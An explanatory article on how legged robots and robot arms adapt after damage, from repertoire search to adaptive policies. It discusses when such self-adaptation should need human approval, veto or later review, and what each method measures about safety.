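# When fast self-adaptation after damage should require human sign-off

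## Damage, adaptation and human approval: the basic terms

Some robots inspect places that are difficult or dangerous for people to enter, such as nuclear plants. Suppose a six-legged one loses a leg halfway through its round. Its engineers designed its gait, the pattern in which it lifts and sets down its feet, for six legs, so with five, the robot drifts off course or falls over. An ordinary robot would then wait for someone to fetch it. Researchers have built robots that instead try other gaits, keep one that works and walk on, within seconds or minutes and without a person's help. A change in behaviour that a robot makes by itself in response to damage or a changed body is called adaptation.

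The practical case for adaptation is strong. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) points to robots in nuclear facilities and under water, whose missions are growing from single inspections to days or weeks of repeated work. A robot that needs rescue after every fault is of little use on such missions. But no engineer has examined the new gait, so nobody knows how hard the robot now strikes the ground, whether it can still stop short of a worker on the walkway, or how long the five remaining legs will bear the extra load. Should the robot have requested human approval before using the gait, and if so, at what point?

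### Policies, simulators and the reality gap

A walking robot acts through a policy: the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Engineers commonly produce policies by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the policy so that the reward grows. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the quantity that training maximises as

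J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ)) ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ is the true state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, and bₜ is the robot's estimate of that state from its sensors. R is the reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over many runs. If the designers leave something out of R, such as the force of a foot against a person's shin, training does not account for it.

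Most of this training happens in a simulator, a program that approximates the physics of the robot and its surroundings. Falls do no damage there, and modern simulators can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. But the approximation is never perfect. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and they measure its effect on a given policy as the difference between J in simulation and J in the real world. One cause of the gap is that a battery's voltage drops under load, so the real motors deliver less torque than the simulated ones. Another is that joints wear and loosen over months, which simulators typically do not capture. Training can also settle on movements that score well only because of an error in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such a policy can be dangerous to the real robot and to people near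 it.

Damage immediately widens the gap between the simulated robot and the real one, because the simulated robot still has all its legs. Engineers can simulate damage too, but they have to guess what form it will take. Kim's simulated robot can lose a whole leg, lose the lower part of a leg or have a leg lock in place, and the severed pieces stay on the ground as debris. The simulation does not cover how material cracks or how the robot would detect the damage.

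### Diagnosis, or trial and error

In the older approach to damage, the robot diagnoses the fault, then runs a contingency plan that engineers prepared for it. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, explain why this often fails. Sensors that monitor every part are expensive. The diagnosis may be wrong, and even when it is right, the robot may have no suitable plan. The number of possible faults is also a problem. The six-legged robot in their experiments has 18 motors. Even if each motor could only work or fail, there would be 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) combinations, not counting bent legs, slipping feet and motors at half power.

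A robot that adapts by trial and error does not need to diagnose the damage. When it detects that it is moving badly, it tries another way of moving and measures the result. The team's press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals* compares this to a person with a painful knee, who can find a tolerable limp without an MRI scan or learning what is wrong. The robot needs a way to measure how well it is doing, but it needs few internal sensors and no catalogue of faults.

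Slow learning held the idea back. According to Cully and colleagues, the fastest learning algorithms of the time either needed human demonstrations or searched very few behaviours, for instance by tuning two parameters in five to ten minutes. Algorithms without those restrictions took hours. Their own method, described in the next section, got a robot with a missing or unpowered leg walking again in about a minute.

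Some recent methods still depend on diagnosing the damage. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) considers a four-legged robot that already has recovery gaits but cannot use them until the failed limb is identified. It trains neural networks on data from the physical robot to locate a single limb failure. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method that calculates a new gait from the damaged robot's equations of motion, without any trials. Its results are therefore limited by how accurately it describes the damaged body.

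The choice between the two approaches matters a good deal for human approval. An engineer wrote and tested the contingency plan before the robot left the workshop, so a person has in effect already approved the response. A diagnosis also gives the person on duty a claim, such as "left front knee motor dead", that a camera image or a current reading can confirm or refute. Trial and error produces a gait and a score, which don't show why the old gait stopped working. The cause matters because a leg that has come off calls for different precautions from a motor that is overheating.

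### Walking again and being safe

Performance is how well the robot does its task, while safety concerns whether it can hurt someone or break further. Research on damage recovery mostly measures performance. Cully and colleagues, for example, measured their walking robot's performance by its speed.

Kim uses a fuller score, q = (s·p·e·u)^¼, which combines speed, straightness of path, energy use and stability. Each component runs from 0 to 1 relative to the undamaged robot. Because the components are multiplied, a single low one reduces the score sharply. A gait with three perfect components and a stability of 0.06 gets about 0.5. The score falls to zero if the robot is unstable for more than 5% of the time. Stability affects safety, since a robot that topples can damage itself or land on someone. But the score doesn't measure contact force, distance to people or strain on the surviving joints,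 so a robot that swings a broken stump out to one side at every step could still score well.

A short test is weak evidence even of performance. Kim's premise is that a gait may do well for a second or two and then deteriorate. In 108 simulated damage tasks, a method that predicts how each gait will hold up over repeated execution cut the share of very poor final gaits by 27.8 percentage points compared with one that judged gaits by their short trials. A person who is told that a new gait has passed its test should therefore want to know how long the test lasted.

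*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that go on changing after deployment, describes the distinction between performance and safety in terms of consequences: a bad update to a physical robot can endanger people nearby as well as reduce performance. A robot can also lose performance without becoming dangerous. One that lies motionless on an empty floor has no performance at all but may be perfectly safe, whereas if it were blocking the only exit from a burning room, its inability to walk would make it a danger.

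### Safe states, escalation and sign-off

To ask for human approval before adapting, a damaged robot first needs a safe state in which to wait. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for data exchange between industrial machines, defines a safe state as one that is "free of hazards". For a damaged robot in the field, a more practical definition is a condition it can hold while it waits, without endangering people or itself. A wheeled cart with its brakes on is usually in a safe state. A machine that has to balance to stay upright may not be safe when it stops, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting separate safety requirements for industrial robots of that kind.

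Escalation means reporting a problem to a person and requesting a decision. It can take more than one step. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, in which an operator who cannot handle a risk can report it to a higher level, such as the developer. In the case of the lost leg, the operator on site can see whether the walkway is clear, but probably has to ask the manufacturer whether the hip joints can bear the new gait for an hour. The manufacturer may not reply until the next morning.

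Sign-off is a person's explicit approval. It may cover a trial, a new behaviour or a return to normal work, and approval of one should not count as approval of the others. An operator might let the robot test gaits in an empty corridor and use the best one to limp back to its dock, but still refuse to let it resume inspections among staff. Nobody can approve every footstep, so a person should approve the update rather than the individual action, as Nguyen and colleagues observe of robots that change themselves.

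### Approval, veto and review

People can have a say before the robot acts, when it is about to act, or afterwards. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the first two by comparing a required approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. With a required approval, the process produces no result without the person's contribution. With a veto, the process runs by default, and the person can stop or change it. So if nobody answers, a damaged robot that needs approval stays where it is, while one subject only to a veto starts walking.

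*Automation* (2003), a chapter of a human factors standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a ten-level scale of automation. At one level, the system executes an action if the user approves it. At the next, it gives the user a limited time to veto the action, and at the one after that, it acts and then informs the user. The standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. Read strictly, that advice would rule out nearly all unsupervised adaptation, since a robot with unknown damage faces great uncertainty. But elsewhere the standard allows automation to override a user who does not have enough time to decide.

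In review afterwards, a person reads the logs, perhaps once a day, and can correct what the robot will do next but not what it has done. For Baum and Laux, the test is whether the person can step in before the decision takes effect, however long the review takes. Review afterwards therefore can't prevent the first dangerous step, but it does let the reviewer find and undo a retained change. A retained change is a change to the policy's weights, the stored skills or the body model that persists after the episode in which the robot made it.

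Baum and Laux add another form, in which people set limits before the system runs. Their example is a car's emergency braking. No driver could approve or correct it in the moment, but someone can adjust the distance at which it triggers.

A gate is not necessarily the strictest of these. Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that software agents ask their own users for approval as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. Similarly, the operator of the five-legged robot wants the inspection finished but also has to judge whether it should continue.

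### Three times

Which of these arrangements is possible depends largely on three durations.

The time to danger runs from the damage to when it could first cause harm. For cars, the standard ISO 26262 calls this the fault tolerant time interval, defined as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. That decision is unlikely to be easier for legged robots. A robot that loses a leg may have a fraction of a second on a staircase but hours on a flat, empty floor.

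The adaptation time is how long the robot needs to notice the problem and find a new behaviour. In Kim's simulations the robot makes at most ten trials of up to 2.25 seconds each, so the search ends within 22.5 seconds. Other methods are slower. Nguyen and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that took up to ten minutes to learn to withstand pushes, and a humanoid that scans new terrain and retrains in a simulated copy of it in just under ten minutes.

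The answer time is how long it takes the robot to get a person's reply. It includes the delay before the message reaches anyone, the time that person needs to understand what has happened, and the time the reply takes to get back to the robot.

If the answer time is shorter than the time to danger, the robot can ask first, though asking delays the adaptation. If a person would answer too late but the robot could adapt in time, insisting on prior approval means accepting the harm. People can then control the adaptation only by setting limits in advance and reviewing it afterwards. If both are too slow, adaptation doesn't help either, and the robot has to reach a safe state by a means its engineers prepared. A safe state, where one exists, lengthens the time to danger, so it can give the robot time to ask when it otherwise could not.

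Fast adaptation is not in itself a reason to skip approval. A robot that can find a new gait in 20 seconds can still wait an hour for an answer if it is lying harmlessly on a flat floor. But speed weakens the operator's veto. If the robot allows 20 seconds for objections and the operator needs two minutes to respond, the operator cannot in practice veto the change.

The durations also affect one another. Each of Kim's trials starts from wherever the previous one left the robot. On a real machine, a trial that begins on a flat floor may end at the top of the stairs, where the time to danger is much shorter. If the robot asks for approval only after finding a satisfactory gait, it may no longer be in a state where it can safely wait for the reply.

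## Searching a stored repertoire of behaviours

Cully and colleagues call their method Intelligent Trial and Error. Before the robot is deployed, a computer searches in simulation for thousands of different ways of walking and stores each one, with its predicted speed, in a collection called a behaviour repertoire. After damage, the robot tries gaits from the repertoire and uses each result to correct its predictions for similar gaits, so a handful of trials can rule out thousands of candidates.

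### Filling the map

Thirty-six numbers define each gait of the six-legged robot. They set how far each joint swings, when in the cycle it swings and how long it stays in its upper position. Each number can take 21 values, so there are more than 10⁴⁷ combinations, far too many to try them all.

Cully and colleagues therefore describe each gait with only six numbers, the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. They round each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible kinds of gait. Each kind is a cell in a map, and each cell holds at most one gait. An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the cells as follows.

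1. It generates 400 random gaits and simulates each for five seconds on an undamaged robot. It records how far the robot moves forward and which cell the gait belongs to, and keeps the fastest gait in each cell.
2. It picks a stored gait at random and makes a copy in which each of the 36 numbers has a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulates the copy. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a slower gait, the copy goes into that cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
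4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has simulated 40 million gaits.

A copy may land in a different cell from its parent. This speeds up the search, because good gaits of different kinds often have a lot in common, and a small change to one can produce another. The whole process took two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced about 13,000 gaits. Allard, Smith and colleagues calculate in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022) that a physical robot would have to walk for 6.3 years to test as many.

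The simulated robot has all its legs throughout. This is acceptable if a gait that does not use the damaged part works much the same after the damage as before, as Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) assume in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*. A varied repertoire will probably contain some gaits that barely use any given leg. When Cully and colleagues removed the middle left leg, some of the gaits that used that leg least were still fast.

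### From a slow gait to a new one

The search starts when performance, here forward speed, falls by more than a threshold the user chooses. The hexapod estimates its speed with a depth camera on its back. Cully and colleagues leave open how a robot might set this threshold itself, and what happens if the search starts too early.

The robot's predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untested behaviours from similar tested ones and states its uncertainty. At first the predictions equal the speeds stored in the map. After some trials, the predicted speed of a gait x is

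μ(x) = M(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − M(χ))

M(x) is the speed stored in the map for gait x. χ stands for the gaits the robot has tried and y for their measured speeds, so y − M(χ) lists the map's errors on those gaits. The vector k holds the correlation between x and each tried gait. The matrix K holds the correlations among the tried gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. The formula adjusts the map's prediction according to the errors on similar gaits. Two gaits count as similar if their six foot-contact shares are close.

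Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for both gait A and gait B, and their correlation is 0.8. With the settings used for the hexapod, that would be the case if the gaits differed only in how long one foot stays on the ground, by about 22 percentage points. The robot tries A and measures 0.05 m/s. With a single trial and no noise, K is simply 1, so the prediction for B becomes

0.30 + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.30) = 0.10 m/s

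The robot now has little reason to try B, although it has never done so. The model's uncertainty about B has also fallen, with the variance dropping from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The prediction for a third gait, C, which has nothing in common with A, stays at its original value of, say, 0.28 m/s.

The robot chooses its next trial using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that relies on such a model to keep the number of trials small. It picks the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x), where σ is the uncertainty in the model's prediction for that gait (the square root of the variance) and κ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain gaits. Cully and colleagues set κ to only 0.05 for the hexapod because most of the exploration had already happened in simulation. In the example, C scores 0.33 and B scores 0.13, so the robot tries C.

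The search stops when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest speed the model predicts for any gait in the map. If C reaches 0.24 m/s and the highest prediction is 0.26 m/s, the threshold is 0.234 m/s and the robot keeps C. If no gait meets the threshold within 20 trials, the robot uses the fastest one it has found, which happened in 2 of 240 experiments.

The stopping threshold is relative to the highest remaining prediction, so it drops as trials go badly. If that prediction were 0.10 m/s, the robot would stop at a gait that reached 0.09 m/s. When the robot stops, it has therefore probably found nearly the best gait in its repertoire, but that gait may still be poor.

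### Results on a hexapod and an arm

Cully and colleagues tested the physical hexapod undamaged, with four kinds of damage and with a makeshift repair to one leg. They ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight separately computed maps. For comparison they used a hand-designed tripod gait, in which the robot stands on three legs while it moves the other three.

| Condition | Tripod gait (m/s) | Median after the search (m/s) |
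|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Ninety per cent of runs needed between 3 and 16 trials, and between 24 and 134 seconds. Each trial lasts about eight seconds. The robot walks for five of them and spends the rest getting into position, settling and working out how far it has moved.

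The tripod gait is a weak comparison because its designers never meant it for a damaged robot. Searching without the map is a better test of the map's value. In simulation, ordinary Bayesian optimisation over all 36 numbers failed to find a working gait. Cully and colleagues did not run this comparison on the physical robot because it would have taken months and repeatedly worn out or broken the machine.

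They also tested a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. Its map stored more than 11,000 arm positions, indexed by where each one put the gripper. The team disabled or misaligned joints in 14 different ways and ran each case 15 times. In 12 of the 14 cases, the arm got within 5 cm of the centre of the bin in every run, with a median of fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs respectively, because the positions that would have worked after the damage were not in the map. In such cases, more trials from the same repertoire may not help.

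### Speed as the only measure

In the hexapod experiments, the trigger for a search, the choice of each trial and the stopping rule all depend on speed, and none of them measures safety. An overheating motor does not start a search unless it slows the robot down. The choice of the next trial ignores the risk that a gait will throw the robot onto its back. The search ends once the robot is fast enough, however roughly it walks. A 2016 variant adds safety constraints.

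Some kinds of damage could make the hexapod flip over, and the camera software then wrongly recorded that it had travelled several metres forwards or backwards. Cully and colleagues set any distance below zero or above two metres to zero, so a gait that overturned the robot got the same score as one that left it standing still. The low score steers the search away from similar gaits, but only after the first fall, and an operator could not tell from the score alone that the robot had fallen.

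The arm could also hit itself. The team judged that one such collision was unlikely to break anything, though hundreds could wear out the gearboxes. When they ran ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the arm for comparison, they first simulated each movement on the damaged arm and rejected any that led to a collision. They skipped this check for Intelligent Trial and Error because the map contained only movements that were free of collisions on the undamaged arm. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but a joint stuck at 45 degrees puts every link beyond it in a different place, so a movement that passed the original screening may cause a collision after the damage.

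### Searching without starting over

Intelligent Trial and Error assumes that the robot returns to the same starting state after each trial, which nobody can arrange inside a damaged reactor building. The reset-free method of Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues removes this requirement. Its repertoire holds about 1,500 short moves, each of which takes the robot to a different nearby spot. After damage, a Gaussian process learns where each move now leads. A move that used to take the robot forwards may now turn it to the right, so the robot can use that move when it needs to turn right.

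A planner then simulates many possible sequences of moves and carries out the first move of the best sequence. It gains 100 points for reaching the target and loses 1,000 for hitting an obstacle. Because it accounts for the model's uncertainty, it tends to keep away from obstacles that the robot might drift into. This is a safety measure, but it covers only collisions with obstacles that the planner knows about. In the experiments, an external camera system supplied the positions of the robot and the obstacles, and the planner would not have accounted for a worker who walked into the arena.

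On a physical hexapod without its middle right leg, the method needed a median of 13 moves per target in one arena and 18 in another, compared with 28 and 25 for the same planner without learning. In simulations with several kinds of damage, on flat and rough ground, the robot recovered between 52% and 80% of its original ability, measured by the number of moves it needed.

The reset-free method makes it harder to say when a person should approve the new behaviour. Intelligent Trial and Error runs a short period of trials and then selects a behaviour, so a robot could ask for approval before the trials or before it adopts the winner. The reset-free robot learns while it carries on with its task, so there is no single new gait to approve. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues want future versions to run all the time to compensate for wear as well as damage. The robot does pause for up to a minute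 between moves while it plans, and an operator who was already watching could use that pause to object.

### Choosing and combining repertoires

One remedy for a repertoire that assumes an intact robot on flat ground is to compute more repertoires. Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search*, gave a hexapod 105 such repertoires, or maps, with 15 for the intact robot and 15 for the loss of each leg. The robot chooses among the maps by multiplying the improvement it can expect from each map's best gait by how well that map has explained the trials so far. The first few trials usually go badly, so a robot that judged maps only by fit would favour those in which no gait works. In five runs per condition, the physical robot found faster gaits than with a single map for the intact robot, even when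 none of the maps matched its shortened rear leg.

*Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) combined this idea with reset-free learning. The paper's hexapod chose among 57 repertoires, computed for different leg damage and floor friction. With one leg blocked, the physical robot reached its goal in all eight runs.

The choice of map shows which predictions are proving useful, but the reason may have little to do with the actual fault. When Pautrat and colleagues put a damaged robot on simulated stairs, the most useful map was not always the one made for those stairs. A map made for harder stairs may have helped because its gaits were more conservative. This gives some reason for caution before telling an operator that the robot has probably lost its left rear leg because the map for that loss fits best.

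Another way to add variety is to build complex behaviours out of simple ones. In the hierarchical method of Allard and colleagues, the bottom layer controls single legs, the middle layer combines leg movements into short walks, and the top layer strings three of those walks together. The robot can reach the same spot in many different ways. A physical hexapod with a missing leg got through a maze with 43% fewer actions than the best alternative in the hardest cases. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that learned its repertoire without a simulator, from five hours of walking in the real world. Its method then outperformed two others in three of five physical damage tests, with two runs of each.

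That robot's designers defined a set of safe states, which in the walking experiments meant staying upright, and the training penalised skills that led outside it. But the robot learned these skills with its body intact, and a skill that keeps a robot upright on four legs may tip it over when only three work. After damage, the robot searched its skills for the one that earned the highest reward, using the same kind of trial and error that Cully and colleagues used.

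Some recent work uses much smaller repertoires, or none. Kim's method chooses among 24 candidate gaits. It penalizes gaits whose predicted performance is uncertain, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error gives them a bonus. In 27 simulated tasks, removing the penalty made the final gaits worse. Such caution would seem to suit safety too, though the penalty covers only uncertainty about how well the robot will walk.

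Kim also found a case in which the search may not be worthwhile. A simulated robot with the joints of one leg locked still walked fairly well with its old gait. The search found a better gait, but the robot walked so poorly during the trials that average quality over the whole recovery was no better than without adaptation, and possibly slightly worse. A trigger based on a drop in speed does not account for poor walking during the trials.

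*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) tests how well a soft robot with a new body and failed actuators can recover in nine trials without a stored repertoire. The robot can fall back on its original, impaired gait. The benchmark reports both how well the robot moves and how much each recovery deforms its body. A person deciding whether to approve a new gait would want a measure like deformation, because speed doesn't show how much the gait deforms the body.

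### What a person could inspect beforehand

A repertoire is finite and exists before the robot is damaged, so a person could in principle watch every behaviour the robot might try. Watching the 13,000 gaits of Cully and colleagues would take about 18 hours at five seconds each. Watching the 105 maps of Pautrat and colleagues, with up to 15,625 gaits each, could take more than 4,500 hours at ten seconds per gait.

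Few reviewers would stay alert through even 18 hours of watching robots walk. Software could calculate the peak force on each joint, the impact of each foot and the clearance under the body for every gait, while a person set the limits and examined the doubtful cases. Designers can also take safety into account when they build the repertoire. Kaushik and colleagues point out that gaits with high joint torque can be given a lower score. MAP-Elites then keeps the gentler of two gaits that lead to the same place, although a harsh gait with no competitor still stays in the repertoire. *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. If the legs of the simulated hexapod collide or its body touches the ground, the simulation ends and the gait's speed counts as zero.

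Designers could organise the map by a quantity that matters for safety, such as the force of each leg on the ground. Cully and colleagues did this in simulation, instead of sorting gaits by contact time, and the search still worked. A reviewer could then exclude whole regions of the map where the forces were too high. Smaller maps would also help, because a reviewer could watch a set as small as Kim's 24 candidates in one short sitting. A smaller map need not produce slower gaits. Pouroullis and colleagues compared maps with between 5,000 and 40,000 cells and got their fastest gaits from one with 10,000.

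The harder problem is that all these figures describe an intact robot. A reviewer might approve a gait because it keeps the robot walking straight down the middle of a corridor, but after damage the same gait might send it into a doorway. The remaining legs may also have to carry more weight than in the simulation, so the recorded joint forces could be too low. The gaits that rely least on the damaged leg should change least, but nobody knows in advance which leg will be damaged.

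Engineers could retest the repertoire on simulated damaged robots. A hexapod can lose one leg in 6 ways and two legs in 15, so testing 13,000 gaits in all 21 cases would take 273,000 simulations. That is less than 1% of the 40 million needed to create the map, and would take about two and a half hours on the same computer. The reviewer would learn which gaits tip the robot over in each case, and could remove them or bar them for that kind of damage. Barring gaits for particular kinds of damage only works if the robot can tell which legs it has lost, and Intelligent Trial and Error was meant to make that diagnosis unnecessary.

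Such tests would still miss most kinds of partial damage, and the reality gap would remain. Kaushik and colleagues report that even a repertoire made for exactly the right situation predicted the physical robot's movements poorly. An advance review can therefore remove gaits that are dangerous in foreseeable cases, but it can't establish that the rest are safe, so approving a repertoire beforehand gives only limited assurance.

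Reviewing single behaviours is also less informative when the robot combines them. A planner that combines 1,500 harmless moves can produce sequences nobody has watched. The repertoires in *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) contain planning templates instead of gaits. A person can probably judge what such a template is meant to do more easily than what 36 joint settings are meant to do, but what the machine does still depends on the situation in which it applies the template.

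The list may also change. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues suggest that engineers could update the simulator with data from the robot, perhaps once a day, and compute a new repertoire. This would be a retained change that the earlier review did not cover. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes an agent that builds its archive of specialised policies while it operates, as the physics around it changes, so a person has nothing in the archive to inspect before deployment.

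## Policies that adjust while they run

A robot that searches a repertoire makes separate trials and then settles on a gait. Other robots adapt without searching, because their policies take in a short record of recent movements as well as the robot's current state. When a leg stops responding as it should, the commands to the other legs soon change. The robot keeps moving throughout, and there may be no single moment when it adopts a new gait.

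### Learning from the last half second

An early version of this idea adapted a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts how the robot will move if it takes a given action. The robot uses these predictions to choose its actions. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained such a model to adapt quickly from very little data, an approach known as meta-learning. During training, the model adjusts to the last M time steps and is then scored on how well it predicts the next K. The method allows for a change in conditions at any time step, so it needs no signal that something has broken.

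In one version, the model adjusts its weights, the numbers that training has set in the network:

θ′ = θ + ψ ∇ (1/M) Σ log p(sₘ₊₁ | sₘ, aₘ)

Here θ stands for the trained weights and θ′ for the adjusted ones. The term log p measures how well the model predicted the state sₘ₊₁ that followed action aₘ in state sₘ. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to improve those predictions, and ψ sets the step size. A second version keeps the weights fixed and maintains a running summary of recent events. Nagabandi and colleagues ran the first version on a small legged robot, which adapted to a missing leg, to slopes and to a load it had to pull. Each adjustment takes less than a second.

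In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, which changes no weights after training. They first trained a walking policy in simulation, giving it 17 numbers that a real robot lacks, which describe such things as friction, payload and motor strength. One network compressed these into eight numbers for the policy to use. A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of commands and movements. For example, if a joint moves less than commanded, the robot may be carrying a heavy load. On the physical robot, the estimate updates ten times a second, while the policy sends commands a hundred times a second.

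The 12 kg robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing, and got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training had included no soft ground, vegetation or stairs. None of these trials tested the robot with damage, and its training varied motor strength by only 10% either way.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers don't have to be a correct diagnosis. Training only requires that they lead to the right action. Two conditions that call for the same response could produce the same eight numbers, so an operator could not reliably use them to tell a weak motor from a slippery floor.

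### LocoFormer

Half a second of history may be too little after major damage. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy with a much longer memory to control many different robots. Their simulator generated about 100,000 random robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, and varied their masses, joint limits and motor settings. None was a copy of a commercial model. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer what it needs to know from how that body responds.

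LocoFormer is a transformer, a type of neural network that relates each new input to earlier ones. It processes time steps in blocks of 128 and keeps its internal results from the previous block. Each layer can reach one block further back, so with six layers, information can carry over from as many as 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

The memory also survives a fall. Each training episode contains several attempts, and the policy learns to maximise the reward over all of them:

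J(π) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t+Hᵢ₋₁) R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The index i counts the attempts, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps used in earlier attempts. Because the sum runs over every attempt, a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if it reveals something that improves the later ones. That is sensible in a simulator, but on a real robot the poor first attempt could be a fall onto someone. The reward terms that Liu and colleagues list cover following commands, posture, smoothness, torque and staying upright, but not contact with people.

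The LocoFormer paper tested its policy in simulation on ten robots that were not used in training, with 1,000 environments for each, and scored how far each robot got towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 without practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. The standard deviation of the 0.96 average was 0.19, which suggests that a few runs failed badly. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A transformer that received the robot's dimensions but had a short memory averaged 0.78, and an older type of network with LocoFormer's training averaged 0.37. The largest gain from practice, from 0.87 to 0.96, came on a two-legged robot without ankle joints. The tests measured performance on unfamiliar bodies, not damaged ones.

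The damage tests used physical robots. In one, the team locked a four-legged Unitree Go2's knee in software while it was walking. Training had included neither this fault nor any three-legged robots. The Go2 tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and was walking again after two to three seconds. In another test, the team cut off a robot's lower legs. At first it only stepped on the spot. After seven or eight seconds (or "tens of seconds", according to a figure caption), it began to swing its thighs widely and walked on its knees.

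The clearest case of learning from falls came from a two-legged robot with no ankle motors, which had very little time to find its balance. It fell on the first attempt, but by the third it walked stably and withstood pushes. Liu and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations and give no success rates, so the tests show that such recoveries are possible but not how often to expect them.

### Training for faults: work from 2026

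Other researchers train for faults directly, by disabling joints in the simulator. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Go2 that carries a robotic arm. The robot leans its body to extend the arm's reach, which is risky if it leans over a leg that can't support it. One network estimates the probability of a fault in each of the 12 leg joints, and in one test it identified the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds. A second network then adjusts the planned lean, and fixed limits keep the lean within about 17 degrees forwards or backwards and 11 degrees to either side.

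In simulation, the robot stayed up in 81% of trials on average after one joint lost all power, compared with 29% for a controller without fault handling. In the physical tests, the robot had to pick up an object from the floor and put it on a table. The team ran 20 trials for each combination of fault and table height.

| Table height | Weakened joint: stayed up / finished | Joint without power: stayed up / finished | Locked joint: stayed up / finished |
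|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

Training had covered weak and dead joints but not locked ones. With a locked joint and the highest table, the robot fell in 6 of 20 trials and stayed up without finishing in another 5. Zhong and colleagues attribute the unfinished trials to limits on how far the robot could lean, and they regard staying upright over finishing as the right priority. The method handles only one faulty joint at a time.

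Heavier robots are less able to correct themselves quickly. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), Gravina, Rossini and colleagues trained a policy to keep a 68 kg four-legged robot walking when any one joint loses power without warning. The policy infers the fault from its last three observations, spanning 0.04 seconds, and can change how fast the robot steps. In simulation, the robot often switched to walking on three legs after a knee failure, but could still use the injured leg after a hip failure. The policy was tested on stairs and slopes in simulation, while the physical robot walked only on flat ground, with one dead knee motor.

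In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg and two failed hind legs. A fault detector chooses which controller runs. In simulation, the separate controllers did better than a single policy for all four conditions, especially when both hind legs had failed. A physical Go2 robot crossed rocky ground on three legs and moved over flat ground using only its front legs.

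*Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a robotic hand with 16 joints as it turns a cube. Software disrupts the commands to one joint by freezing them, restricting their range, dropping some of them, weakening them, delaying them or shifting them by a fixed amount. In simulation, the hand kept the cube turning without dropping it in 91.3% of faulty runs with adaptation, compared with 87.7% under the policy trained only on a healthy hand.

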